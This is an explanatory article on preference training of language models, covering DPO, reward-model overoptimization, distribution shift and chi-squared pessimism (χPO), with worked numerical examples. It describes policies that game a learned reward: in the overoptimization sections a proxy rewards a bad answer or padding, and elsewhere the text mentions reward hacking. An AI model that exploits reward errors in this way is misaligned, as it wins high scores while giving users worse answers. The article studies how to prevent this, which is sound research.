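# Pessimism and distributional robustness in preference optimization, and the failures each prevents

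## How a model is trained on preferences

Preference optimization is the stage of training in which a language model learns from comparisons. A person picks the better of two responses to the same prompt, and training makes responses like the chosen one more probable. The comparisons cover only a small part of what a model could write, and the prompts and tastes behind them may differ from those in later use. Two families of methods account for these limits by making training more cautious. Pessimistic methods value a response at the low end of the range the data allow, so a response with little evidence behind it gets a low score. Distributionally robust methods train the model for the worst case in a set of data distributions close to the observed one.

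Both families modify the same basic procedure, which dates from the early 2020s and is still widely used. *WildTrace* (2026) lists three usual steps after a model's initial training on raw text: supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates well-written answers; direct preference optimization, explained below; and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and learns to favor those that score higher. For mathematics or code, a program can often supply the score. No such program exists for open-ended writing, so developers still use a score learned from human choices, as *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published training recipe, does.

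### One comparison

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) includes a language model's answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" One answer was "A sponge", and another was that a pipe was probably having trouble staying full. If a labeler compares these two responses and picks the sponge, the prompt, the two responses and the choice make up one preference pair. A preference dataset holds tens or hundreds of thousands of these pairs.

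Theorists treat the language model as a policy, a rule that gives each prompt x a probability distribution over responses y. The reference policy, written π₀ here, is the model at the start of preference training, usually after supervised fine-tuning. The data policy is the model, or mixture of models, that wrote the responses in the dataset. In the textbook account the two are the same: the fine-tuned model writes both responses to each prompt and then becomes the starting point for preference training. In practice they often differ. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives the data policy its own symbol because preference data can come from many sources, and in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026), three families of models wrote equal shares of one dataset. The distinction matters because the data are informative about the responses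 that the data policy tends to write, whatever the reference policy is.

### From choices to a learned reward

A choice between two answers is a single bit. To get a score for each answer, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that each response has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that the probability of choosing y₁ over y₂ is

P(y₁ over y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / (exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

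where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the sponge has a reward one point above the pipe's, people pick it 73% of the time. A three-point lead gives 95%, and equal rewards give an even split.

The reward model is a network that estimates r. Developers typically take the fine-tuned language model, add a final layer that outputs one number, and adjust the weights so that the formula assigns high probability to the choices people made. The loss for each pair is −log σ(r̂(x, y₁) − r̂(x, y₂)), where y₁ is the chosen response and r̂ is the network's estimate of r. If the network scores the sponge one point above the pipe, the loss on our pair is 0.31. If it scores the sponge one point below, the loss is 1.31.

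The formula uses only the difference between two responses' rewards. Adding ten points to the reward of every answer to the riddle changes no predicted choice, so we can't tell from comparisons whether the answers to a prompt are all good or all bad. The formula also puts responses on a single scale. If most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no reward function reproduces their choices, and Tang and colleagues point out that maximizing a reward is then an imperfect goal to begin with.

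### Training the policy against the reward

With a reward model in hand, the obvious next step is to look for the policy π with the highest average score. Developers add a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, and the standard objective becomes

maximize over π: average of r̂(x, y) − β × KL(π, π₀),

where the average runs over the prompts and over the responses that π gives to them. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another, and the number β sets the price of distance. The reason for the penalty was already a form of caution. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, adds it at every token (roughly, every word or part of a word) to mitigate overoptimization of the reward model.

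The objective has an exact solution:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r̂(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Each response's reference probability is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score, and Z(x) rescales the results so that they sum to one. Suppose only our two answers exist, the reference policy gives the sponge 20% and the pipe 80%, and the sponge's learned score is one point higher. With β = 0.5, the sponge's odds against the pipe are multiplied by e² ≈ 7.4, and its probability rises to about 65%. With β = 5 it rises only to 23%, and with β = 0.1 it rises above 99.9%. A small β thus lets a modest difference in score override nearly everything the reference policy had learned, which is desirable if the score is right.

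Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real model, because it sums over every possible response. Developers instead approximate the solution with reinforcement learning. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts probability toward the ones that scored well.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way around both the reward model and the sampling. Their method, DPO, takes three lines. Solve the formula above for the reward; subtract the rewards of the two responses in a pair, which cancels Z(x); and put the difference into the Bradley-Terry loss:

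r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = β log(π(y₁ | x)/π₀(y₁ | x)) − β log(π(y₂ | x)/π₀(y₂ | x))

DPO loss = average over pairs of −log σ(β log(π(y₁ | x)/π₀(y₁ | x)) − β log(π(y₂ | x)/π₀(y₂ | x)))

The last line contains only the policy, the reference policy and the data, so ordinary supervised training can minimize it. The two-answer example shows that the derivation preserves the original reward difference of one point. If a policy raises the probability of the sponge answer from 20% to 65% and lowers that of the pipe answer from 80% to 35%, the implied reward difference at β = 0.5 is 0.5 × (log 3.25 − log 0.4375), which is again one point. In this sense the policy is also a reward model. During training, each pair influences the policy in proportion to how badly the implied rewards misorder it, so pairs that the policy already ranks correctly by a wide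 margin have little further effect.

Basic DPO trains on a fixed set of preference pairs and never samples from the policy it is training. This saves compute, but it also means that DPO gets no new comparisons when the policy starts to favor responses unlike any in the set. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) studies online versions, in which the current policy keeps generating new pairs and a model judges them. When the policy that generated the data is unknown, Rafailov and colleagues first train a reference policy to imitate the preferred responses in the dataset, to reduce the mismatch between the two policies.

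### Two measures of distance

The choice of divergence turns out to matter a good deal. For a single prompt, the KL divergence of π from π₀ is the sum over responses of π(y) × log(π(y)/π₀(y)). The chi-squared divergence is, in the convention of Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*,

χ²(π, π₀) = ½ × sum over responses of π₀(y) × (π(y)/π₀(y) − 1)².

Many textbooks omit the factor of ½. Both quantities are zero when the two policies agree, and they part company over rare responses. Take again a world of two responses, and let training raise one of them to a probability of 50% from various starting points:

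| Reference probability of the response | Probability after training | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 0.51 | 0.89 |
| 1% | 50% | 1.61 | 12.1 |
| 0.1% | 50% | 2.76 | 124.6 |

Suppose a policy puts half its probability on a response that the reference policy almost never produces. Each time that response becomes ten times rarer under the reference policy, the KL divergence grows by a little over one nat, while the chi-squared divergence grows at least tenfold. This is because KL depends on the logarithm of the probability ratio and chi-squared on its square. The KL divergence can therefore stay moderate even when the response is very rare under the reference policy.

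If the reference policy also wrote the data, a response with a reference probability of 0.1% turns up about once in a thousand samples, so its learned score rests on very little data. Huang and colleagues measure this with a coverage coefficient, the average of π(y)/π₀(y) over responses sampled from π. A large value means that the data cover the policy poorly. The coefficient equals 1 + 2χ², so it is about 25 in the table's second row and 250 in the third. Chi-squared divergence therefore directly measures how little evidence there is for the responses a policy is most likely to produce. KL divergence is much less sensitive to this problem. It never exceeds twice the chi-squared divergence, but it can be small when the chi-squared divergence is very large.

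### The gold-reward experiment

Researchers had often seen models get worse under prolonged training against a reward model, but measuring the effect was expensive because every point on the curve needed many new human judgments. In 2022, Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, made it practical to measure how limited evidence about preferences affects a policy. They replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT work and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. The researchers used these labels to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then trained policies against a proxy alone and recorded both the proxy and gold scores.

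They optimized for the proxy score with reinforcement learning, mostly without a KL penalty, and with best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses to a prompt from the policy and keeps the highest-scoring one. Best-of-n doesn't change the policy's weights, but it shifts the distribution of responses by a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 6 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000.

Under both methods the proxy score kept rising with distance from the initial policy. The gold score rose with it at first, then flattened, peaked and fell. This pattern is overoptimization: true quality falls while the learned reward under optimization keeps rising. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score with

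best-of-n: d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × log d),

where a captures the early gain and b the eventual loss. They chose the first formula from data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it at n = 60,000, where it held up. That makes the curve more than a convenient summary of points already collected. Larger proxies had a smaller b, and more comparisons also helped, though below about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance. A policy of 6 billion parameters gained less from the training than one of 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

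With a 12-million-parameter proxy, the highest-scoring of 10 responses to the riddle was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The highest-scoring of 100 was a description of a tornado full of sharp debris, with a proxy score of 0.90 but a gold score of −0.34. The larger sample included an answer that the proxy overrated. Results for a single prompt are noisy, however. At n = 30,000, the highest-scoring response was about potholes and had a gold score of 0.55, better than the sponge answer. The smooth rise and fall in gold score appears only in averages over many prompts.

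Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline in the gold score to responses that leave the range of the proxy's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better within that range, a proxy may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. The researchers inferred this cause from the shape of the curves and did not isolate it, but it fits the arithmetic of coverage. Plain measurement error would not explain the decline. If the proxy equaled the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, choosing responses with higher proxy scores would still raise the gold score on average, though by less than the proxy score rose. With equal variance in noise and quality, each extra proxy point would raise the expected gold score by half a point.

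With a KL penalty, training settled closer to the initial policy, but at any given distance from that policy the gold score was no better than without the penalty. The effect was the same as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may be sensitive to their training settings. Because the gold model is itself a reward model, the experiment measures the gap between a proxy and its labels but does not measure any gap between the labels and what people really want. It has nonetheless become the field's standard test, and Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) ran it with a 70-billion-parameter gold model in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*.

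In this design, only the policy changes, while the prompts come from the same source throughout and the gold model stays fixed. After deployment, users may ask different things from the people who supplied the training prompts, or want different answers. Pessimistic and distributionally robust methods both train the policy to do well in the worst case that an imagined adversary could choose within set limits. The failures a method guards against depend on what the adversary may change. In pessimistic methods, it may change the scores of responses that the data barely cover, and in distributionally robust methods, it may change the prompts and preferences themselves.

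## Two failures that are both called distribution shift

Researchers use "distribution shift" for two different problems. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it for a policy that, after training, writes responses unlike those the reward model learned from. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri et al., 2025) uses it mostly for users whose preferences differ from the annotators'. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (Sahu and Wells, 2025) describes this same mismatch, then refers to "distribution shift, also known as overoptimization".

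The two problems can occur separately. In Gao and colleagues' gold-reward experiment, quality fell even though only the policy changed. A policy can also please its annotators exactly as much as predicted during training and still disappoint users whose preferences differ from theirs.

### One identity

P stands for the conditions of training and Q for the conditions of use. Each has its own distribution of prompts and its own true reward. The reward r_P would best fit the annotators' recorded choices if they made unlimited comparisons covering every response to every training prompt. The reward r_Q is the equivalent for users. The learned reward r̂ estimates r_P from limited data.

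For a given policy, write V(P, r) for the average of a reward r over prompts from P and the policy's own responses to them. Training reports the value V(P, r̂), and users get V(Q, r_Q). The gap between the two is

V(P, r̂) − V(Q, r_Q) =

[V(P, r̂) − V(P, r_P)] (reward error)

\+ [V(P, r_P) − V(Q, r_P)] (prompt shift)

\+ [V(Q, r_P) − V(Q, r_Q)] (preference shift).

This holds for any policy because the intermediate values cancel. Prompt shift and preference shift together make up the external shift. The policy-induced shift causes harm through the reward error, which is averaged over responses that training has made more common.

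Comparisons determine Bradley-Terry rewards only up to a constant for each prompt, so these values need an adjustment. If medical questions were more common in use than in training, choosing a different constant for their answers would change the prompt shift by an arbitrary amount. Subtracting the average reward of the reference policy's responses to each prompt cancels the constants. Each V then measures how much the policy gains over the reference policy.

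Suppose that 80% of training prompts are about code and 20% about medicine, while users ask about each equally often. A policy has these gains over the reference policy:

| Prompts | Gain by the learned reward | True gain for annotators | True gain for users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Medicine | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The gain measured in training is 1.8, but users get 0.75. Of the missing 1.05 points, reward error accounts for 0.5, prompt shift for 0.3 and preference shift for 0.25. The last two figures come from switching to the users' prompts first and their preferences second. In the reverse order, prompt shift would account for 0.15 and preference shift for 0.4, but their sum would still be 0.55.

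### How training enlarges the reward error

A reward model overrates some responses and underrates others, and on its training data these errors may largely cancel. They stop canceling once the policy selects responses by their learned scores, r̂. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) describes this selection as an exponential tilting of the reference policy, which multiplies each response's probability by exp(r̂/β). If two answers are equally good and equally common under the reference policy, but the reward model overrates one of them by a point, training with β = 0.5 raises that answer's share from 50% to 88%. The average learned reward rises by 0.38 even though the true reward hasn't changed.

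Tang, Chen and He (2026) prove a limit on this effect in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the approach that uses a reward model.) The reward error is at most C times the reward model's root-mean-square error on its own training distribution, where C is the square root of the coverage coefficient. If a policy puts half its probability on one response, C is about 5 when that response has a reference probability of 1%, and about 16 when it has a reference probability of 0.1%.

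Tang, Chen and He assume rewards between 0 and 1. On that scale, even a root-mean-square error as low as 0.02 allows a reward error of 0.10 for the first policy and 0.32 for the second. A reward model that is wrong only about the one rare response comes very close to these limits, because a mistake about one response in a thousand barely affects the average over the data.

### Two tests

To tell the two failures apart, first consider a policy that stays with responses the data cover well. Suppose a dataset contains long and short answers in equal numbers. Annotators prefer the long answer by one point, and users prefer the short one by one point. With thousands of comparisons, the learned difference is close to one point, and with β = 0.5 the policy gives the long answer 88% of the time. The coverage coefficient is only 1.6, so the reward error is close to zero. The annotators gain 0.38 points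 and the users lose 0.38, so the external shift is 0.76.

Coverage is best when the policy equals the data policy, where the coefficient is 1. But if the data policy is also the reference policy, every gain at that point is zero by definition, and so is every term of the identity. The example therefore uses a policy slightly different from the reference policy.

The other test is to keep the same annotators and source of prompts but let the data grow without limit until every response is covered. The reward error then vanishes, since enough comparisons would show that the overrated answer above was no better than its rival. The external shift of 0.76 would not change, because more votes from people who like long answers contain no information about people who like short ones.

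This second test assumes the reward model can represent r_P. If it can't, even unlimited data give only the best approximation on the responses in the data, which may be poor on the responses the policy moves to. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that training may then miss the best policy even with unlimited comparisons. The remaining error is still policy-induced, because it depends on how far the policy has moved from the data.

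Outside toy examples, the terms are hard to separate. Researchers often test a reward model by training it on one preference dataset and evaluating it on another. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) does this and warns that the datasets differ in several respects at once, which means a drop in accuracy between them can't be traced to a single cause. HelpSteer3, for instance, has much longer prompts than Anthropic's helpfulness data and uses graded judgments from several annotators, while UltraFeedback takes its preferences from GPT-4's ratings.

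In *TPO*, Jian and Yang (2026) instead construct the shifts one at a time. They replace words in the prompts with synonyms to create a prompt shift, and they change the mixture of two reward functions to create a preference shift. They then measure how often the trained policy ranks ready-made pairs of responses correctly. This isolates external shift well, but it does not measure reward error on responses that the policy writes itself.

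### Where researchers have drawn the line

The distinction is older than its use for language models. *Double Pessimism is Provably Efficient for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Blanchet, Lu and colleagues, 2023) studies agents that learn from a fixed dataset of past actions, such as a robot trained on records from a simulator. The robot may choose actions that are rare in the records, and the real world may differ from the simulator. The paper treats these as separate sources of shift, and its "double pessimism" guards against both.

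Xu and colleagues apply the distinction to preference training. They call a drift in users' preferences exogenous and a mismatch between the learned policy and the policy that produced the data endogenous. Their two robust versions of DPO address the exogenous kind. Their guarantees assume that the response pairs vary in every direction of a fixed set of features, under every distribution in the ambiguity set. This assumption removes much of the endogenous problem, because it means the data cover every kind of response. Xu and colleagues leave reward hacking, in which a policy exploits errors in the learned reward, to future work.

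Jian and Yang further divide external shift into changes in the prompts, changes in preferences and changes in the proportions of different groups. The identity above has no separate term for a change in group proportions. Such a change counts as prompt shift to the extent that the groups ask different things, and as preference shift to the extent that they like different answers.

### Will more data settle what people prefer?

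Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, argue that only the preference data needs protection from distribution shift. They reason that developers control the process that produces prompts and responses, so uncertainty about these shrinks as the data grows. But more data is unlikely to settle which responses are preferred, because AI judges make errors and people are subjective, inconsistent and liable to change their minds. Kim and colleagues therefore designed DPO-PRO, a variant of DPO that is robust only to changes in preferences.

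The first half of this argument doesn't account for prompt shift. More prompts from the same pool describe that pool more precisely, but they don't show what users will ask next year.

The second half confuses the randomness of one vote with uncertainty about the share of votes. If 60% of annotators prefer answer A, no amount of data will make the next vote predictable. But 100 votes estimate the share with a standard error of about 5 percentage points, and 2,400 votes reduce it to 1 point. DPO-PRO needs this share as an input, and Kim and colleagues suggest estimating it by averaging several annotators' votes. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses four public datasets with more than one judgment per comparison, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2.

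A precise share still leaves open what the disagreement means. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) separates noise, such as lapses of attention or unclear instructions, from signal, meaning real differences in belief and experience. An even split of votes fits either. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that a single anonymous vote from each person, however many people vote, can't distinguish three situations:

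- everyone chooses at random;
- half the people always prefer A and the other half always prefer B;
- nobody has a preference, but the form requires a choice.

Asking the same people again separates the first two situations. If everyone chooses at random, two votes from the same person disagree half the time, just like votes from two different people. With two fixed camps, different people still disagree half the time, but nobody disagrees with themselves. An option to abstain would reveal the third situation. So more data can uncover a stable mixture of views if they include repeated questions. The proof assumes that a person's repeated answers are independent given their stable views, so annotators who remember their first answer would look more settled than they are.

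Consistency doesn't guarantee that a vote measures the right thing. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues note in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that one annotator may read "helpful" as "informative" and another as "emotionally supportive". Both would answer the same way if asked again, and their disagreement would look like a difference in taste. Inconsistent answers also don't just average out. In the two datasets that Ghafouri and colleagues examined, removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13 points on a 100-point scale.

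This means part of the DPO-PRO argument still holds. More votes of the same kind reduce the sampling error in the annotators' share, but they don't correct a systematic fault in how annotators answer or make annotators resemble users.

### Hard cases

Some failures seem to belong to both categories, or to neither. One example is a failure on a new kind of prompt where the reward model is also wrong. Suppose users begin to ask legal questions, which the training prompts did not include. The reward model would misjudge the answers, but training never used its scores on legal answers. The policy answers by generalizing from other prompts, and any quality it loses counts as prompt shift.

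The classification changes if developers add legal prompts to reinforcement learning without collecting any legal comparisons. This is easy to do because reinforcement learning needs only prompts and scores. Legal prompts are now part of P, the policy moves toward whatever the reward model overrates, and the loss counts as reward error. Tang, Chen and He account for this by bounding their factor C by the product of a prompt factor and a response factor. If legal questions make up 1% of the labeled prompts and half of those used in reinforcement learning, the prompt factor is about 5. If the response factor is also 5, the bound allows a root-mean-square error of 0.02 to grow to as much as 0.5. If the labeled data contain no legal questions, the prompt factor is infinite and the bound gives no protection.

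**Random label errors** can cause both reward error and preference shift. In a small dataset, a few wrong labels can make a bad answer look good, and the policy then moves toward it. This is a reward error, and more data would correct it. A constant error rate also has a lasting effect. If people prefer A 90% of the time and 30% of labels are flipped at random, only 66% of the recorded votes favor A, and the reward difference shrinks from 2.2 points to 0.7. More data from the same source would not restore the difference, so this part is a preference shift between the recorded votes and what users want. The shift is mild because the better answer still ranks first and users gain more than the training metrics indicate.

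The ranking reverses when the error rate exceeds 50%. Kim and colleagues test flip rates of 30% and 60% as low and high noise. At 60%, the example's 90% preference for A becomes a 58% preference for B, so the labels are systematically misleading.

With **a minority that is outvoted in the data**, the answer depends on who the users are. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer long answers and 30% prefer short ones. The learned reward then favors long answers by 0.85 points. If the reference policy gives both equally often, training with β = 0.1 makes the policy give the long answer more than 99.9% of the time. If most users prefer short answers, this is a plain preference shift, and Xu and colleagues use a case of this kind to introduce their methods. But if users have the same 70–30 mixture as annotators, P and Q are identical and every term in the identity is zero, even though three users in ten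 almost always get the answer they like less. The failure then comes from maximizing an average, and detecting it requires calculating the users' value separately for each group.

Sometimes even the average reward can't be inferred from the votes. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) constructs a population of several types of people whose combined votes split evenly on every pair of responses, although one response has the highest average reward. This can happen because a vote reveals little about how strongly a person feels.

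The last case is **a mistake that all annotators share**. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists a common one, mistaking longer answers for more helpful ones. If annotators reliably choose padded answers, the learned reward predicts their votes well and rests on many comparisons, so a pessimistic method has no basis for lowering the score. DPO-PRO doesn't help either, because the range of vote shares it guards against shrinks to nothing as the votes approach unanimity. If users make the same mistake, the identity shows no gap.

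If we defined r_Q as real usefulness instead of what users choose, the mistake would count as a preference shift. A robust method with a large enough ambiguity set would include the truth, but it would also include a world in which people want even more padding, and the votes contain no evidence favoring one over the other. Neither kind of caution is designed for this case. The remedies that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* suggests, such as evaluations that control for length, work by adding information that the votes lack.

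## Pessimism through a chi-squared penalty

More comparisons would reduce the reward error, but developers often have to work with a fixed dataset. Huang and colleagues ask whether overoptimization is then unavoidable because the dataset lacks the necessary information, or whether existing methods use its information poorly. They argue mostly for the second explanation, drawing on offline reinforcement learning, which studies how to learn good behavior from a fixed record of past actions.

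### Greedy and pessimistic learners

Suppose a dataset holds 400 ratings of one response, averaging 0.7, and four ratings of another, averaging 0.8. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 0.4, the two averages have standard errors of 0.02 and 0.2. A greedy learner picks the second response because its average is higher. A pessimistic learner might subtract two standard errors from each average, leaving 0.66 and 0.40, and so pick the first.

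The same reasoning applies to whole policies. Write V(π) for a policy's true average reward, V̂(π) for the estimate from data, and w(π) for a margin wide enough that the estimate is never off by more than w(π). Let π̂ be the policy the learner chooses and μ any other policy we might compare it with. A greedy learner maximizes V̂, so

V(π̂) ≥ V̂(π̂) − w(π̂) ≥ V̂(μ) − w(π̂) ≥ V(μ) − w(μ) − w(π̂).

A pessimistic learner maximizes V̂ − w, so

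V(π̂) ≥ V̂(π̂) − w(π̂) ≥ V̂(μ) − w(μ) ≥ V(μ) − 2w(μ).

The greedy guarantee depends on w(π̂), the margin of the policy the learner returns. That could be any policy, so the guarantee is useful only if the data cover all of them, a condition called all-policy coverage. The only margin in the pessimistic guarantee is that of μ, which makes it a single-policy guarantee. It holds for every μ at once, so the learner does nearly as well as the best policy that the data cover well.

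Huang and colleagues trace this theory to several papers, including Jin, Yang and Wang's *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020) and a 2021 paper by Rashidinejad and colleagues. For preference data, they credit Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) with showing that the performance of both DPO and ordinary reinforcement learning depends on all-policy coverage, and with a pessimistic algorithm that avoids this dependence. Those results cover only policies built from a fixed list of known features, so they don't cover language models.

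The margin is hard to compute in practice. In *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025) subtract an explicit margin from each estimated reward. When there are few enough prompts and responses to list in a table, the margin is proportional to one over the square root of how often each prompt-response pair occurs. But a language model rarely writes the same long answer twice, so nearly every count would be zero or one. Theorists have a substitute for linear models, but in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) note that it offers little guidance for modern language models.

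### Chi-squared divergence as a margin

Huang and colleagues get around the problem with a margin for the policy as a whole. It relies on the limit on reward error given earlier, √C(π) × ε. Here C(π) is the coverage coefficient, 1 + 2χ²(π, π₀), and ε is the reward model's root-mean-square error over the reference policy's responses. Assume that the reference policy wrote the data, and let e(y) be the error on response y. For one prompt, the limit then follows in a single line:

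sum of π(y) × |e(y)| = sum of [π(y)/√π₀(y)] × [√π₀(y) × |e(y)|] ≤ √C(π) × ε.

The last step uses the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, which bounds a sum of products by the product of the square roots of two sums of squares. Here the sum of π(y)²/π₀(y) is C(π), and the sum of π₀(y) × e(y)² is ε². Huang and colleagues prove a version for the difference in reward between two responses, since only differences can be learned from comparisons. Chi-squared divergence therefore controls how well a reward model's accuracy transfers from the data to a new policy, without any need to count how often a response occurs.

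KL divergence lacks this property because it never exceeds the logarithm of C(π). Take a reward model with ε = 0.05 and a penalty weight of β = 0.1:

| Coverage coefficient | Reward error could reach | KL penalty is at most | Chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 4.95 |
| 400 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 19.95 |

Close to the reference policy, either the KL or the chi-squared penalty can outweigh the possible error. Farther away, the possible error grows with the square root of the coverage coefficient and exceeds the KL penalty, which grows more slowly. A larger β would delay this, but it would also restrain the policy where the learned reward is right. The chi-squared penalty grows in proportion to the coefficient, so it remains larger than the possible error.

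### From DPO to χPO

The most direct use of this idea is to replace the KL penalty in the standard objective with β × χ²(π, π₀). The best policy then multiplies each response's reference probability by

1 + (r̂(x, y) − λ(x))/β,

or by zero where this expression is negative. The number λ(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. The multiplier grows linearly with the learned reward, whereas under a KL penalty it grows exponentially.

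Developers can optimize this objective with reinforcement learning and a separate reward model, but the zeros block a DPO-style shortcut. DPO works because the policy's probabilities determine the reward differences between responses. If a response has probability zero, its reward could be anything below a certain level. Huang and colleagues therefore keep the KL penalty and add the chi-squared penalty to it:

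maximize over π: average of r̂(x, y) − β × χ²(π, π₀) − β × KL(π, π₀).

The KL term keeps every probability above zero. Write z for the ratio π(y | x)/π₀(y | x). The two divergences together are the average, over the reference policy's responses, of

½(z − 1)² + z log z,

whose derivative is z + log z. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one response to another must bring no net gain, so each response's reward equals its marginal penalty plus a constant for the prompt:

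r̂(x, y) = β × (z + log z) + constant(x).

With KL alone, the right-hand side would be β × log z plus a constant. The remaining steps are the same as in DPO. With φ(z) = z + log z, they give

χPO loss = average over pairs of −log σ(β φ(π(y₁ | x)/π₀(y₁ | x)) − β φ(π(y₂ | x)/π₀(y₂ | x))).

Huang and colleagues call the method χPO, for chi-squared preference optimization. Replacing φ(z) with log z gives DPO, so implementing χPO means changing about one line of DPO code. The full algorithm also clips the difference inside σ to the range [−2R, 2R], where true rewards range from 0 to R.

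The additional z has little effect on responses that become rarer, for which log z dominates, but a large effect on those that become more common. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the KL solution can multiply a response's probability by up to e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The mixed penalty limits this factor to 1 + 1/β = 11. The guarantee below would also hold with any smaller positive weight on the KL term.

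### The guarantee

For every comparison policy μ at once, Huang and colleagues prove that with high probability, up to constant factors,

V(μ) − V(π̂) ≤ ε√C(μ) + β C(μ) + ε²/β.

Here ε² is a bound on the reward model's squared error that shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of comparisons. The first term, ε√C(μ), is the error in estimating the value of μ. The term βC(μ) is the bias from the penalty, which makes μ look worse than it is, so the learner may pass over a good policy far from the reference.

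The term ε²/β is the cost of overoptimization, and it contains the main idea of the proof. Any policy trained by χPO is the exact optimum of the mixed objective for the rewards that its own probabilities imply. Minimizing the χPO loss therefore fits a reward model and optimizes it pessimistically in one step. Those implied rewards may overrate the learned policy by up to ε√C(π̂), but its penalty is at least β(C(π̂) − 1)/2. Since the penalty grows faster than the possible error, the error minus the penalty can never exceed

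ε²/(2β) + β/2,

however far the policy moves. C(π̂) drops out of the bound, just as w(π̂) did for the pessimistic learner.

A larger β increases the bias and reduces overoptimization. The two terms balance at β = ε/√C(μ), where each equals ε√C(μ). The number of comparisons needed to come within a given distance of μ's value is then proportional to C(μ). Matching a policy with a coverage coefficient of 50 takes 25 times as many comparisons as matching one with a coefficient of 2. The reference policy has a coefficient of 1, so with enough data χPO can't end up much worse than the model it started from.

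Choosing this β requires knowing C(μ) for a good policy that nobody has found yet. Developers can instead set β in proportion to ε, but Barla and colleagues point out that the number of comparisons needed then grows with C(μ)². For a coefficient of 25, this means 25 times more data. Huang and colleagues prove that, when the policies come from a class of reward models containing the true reward, some value of β gives the better rate for all comparison policies at once. They don't know how to find it from data.

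Zhao and colleagues reach a result that looks stronger because they score a policy by its true reward minus its penalty. With a KL penalty, they prove that the amount of data needed must grow with the coverage coefficient of the best policy, but with a chi-squared penalty it doesn't depend on coverage, even if the learner uses a plain estimate of the reward with no explicit margin. This is because the chi-squared penalty keeps both the learned policy and the ideal one close to the reference. But the score penalizes distance from the reference for its own sake, while users care only about the true reward. Coverage still matters for the true reward, through the C(μ) terms in Huang and colleagues' bound.

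### Four responses

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with one prompt and four responses. Two responses are common, one decent and one worthless. The other two are rare, one excellent and one worthless. The learner is given all of this except which rare response is excellent, so it has only two candidate reward functions.

With ten comparisons, each rare response has a reference probability of 5%. About 12% of such datasets contain neither of them. Both reward functions then fit the data equally well, and the learner may pick the wrong one. Solving the two objectives for that case with β = 0.1 gives:

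| Response | True reward | Learned reward | Reference policy | KL penalty | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, decent | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 6.3% | 72.3% |
| Common, worthless | 0 | 0 | 40% | under 0.1% | 1.6% |
| Rare, excellent | 1 | 0 | 5% | under 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Rare, worthless | 0 | 1 | 5% | 93.7% | 25.9% |
| **Average true reward** | | | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.36 |

Both policies use the same wrong reward function. With the KL penalty, the policy puts nearly all its probability on a response absent from the data, and the true reward falls to a tenth of its starting value. χPO also raises that response's probability, about fivefold, but it moves even more probability to the decent response and ends up better than the reference policy.

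The example also reproduces a known behavior of DPO, which sometimes lowers the probability of both the chosen and the rejected responses in its training data. Here the dataset contains only the two common responses. The KL solution makes both rarer, while χPO makes the decent one more common.

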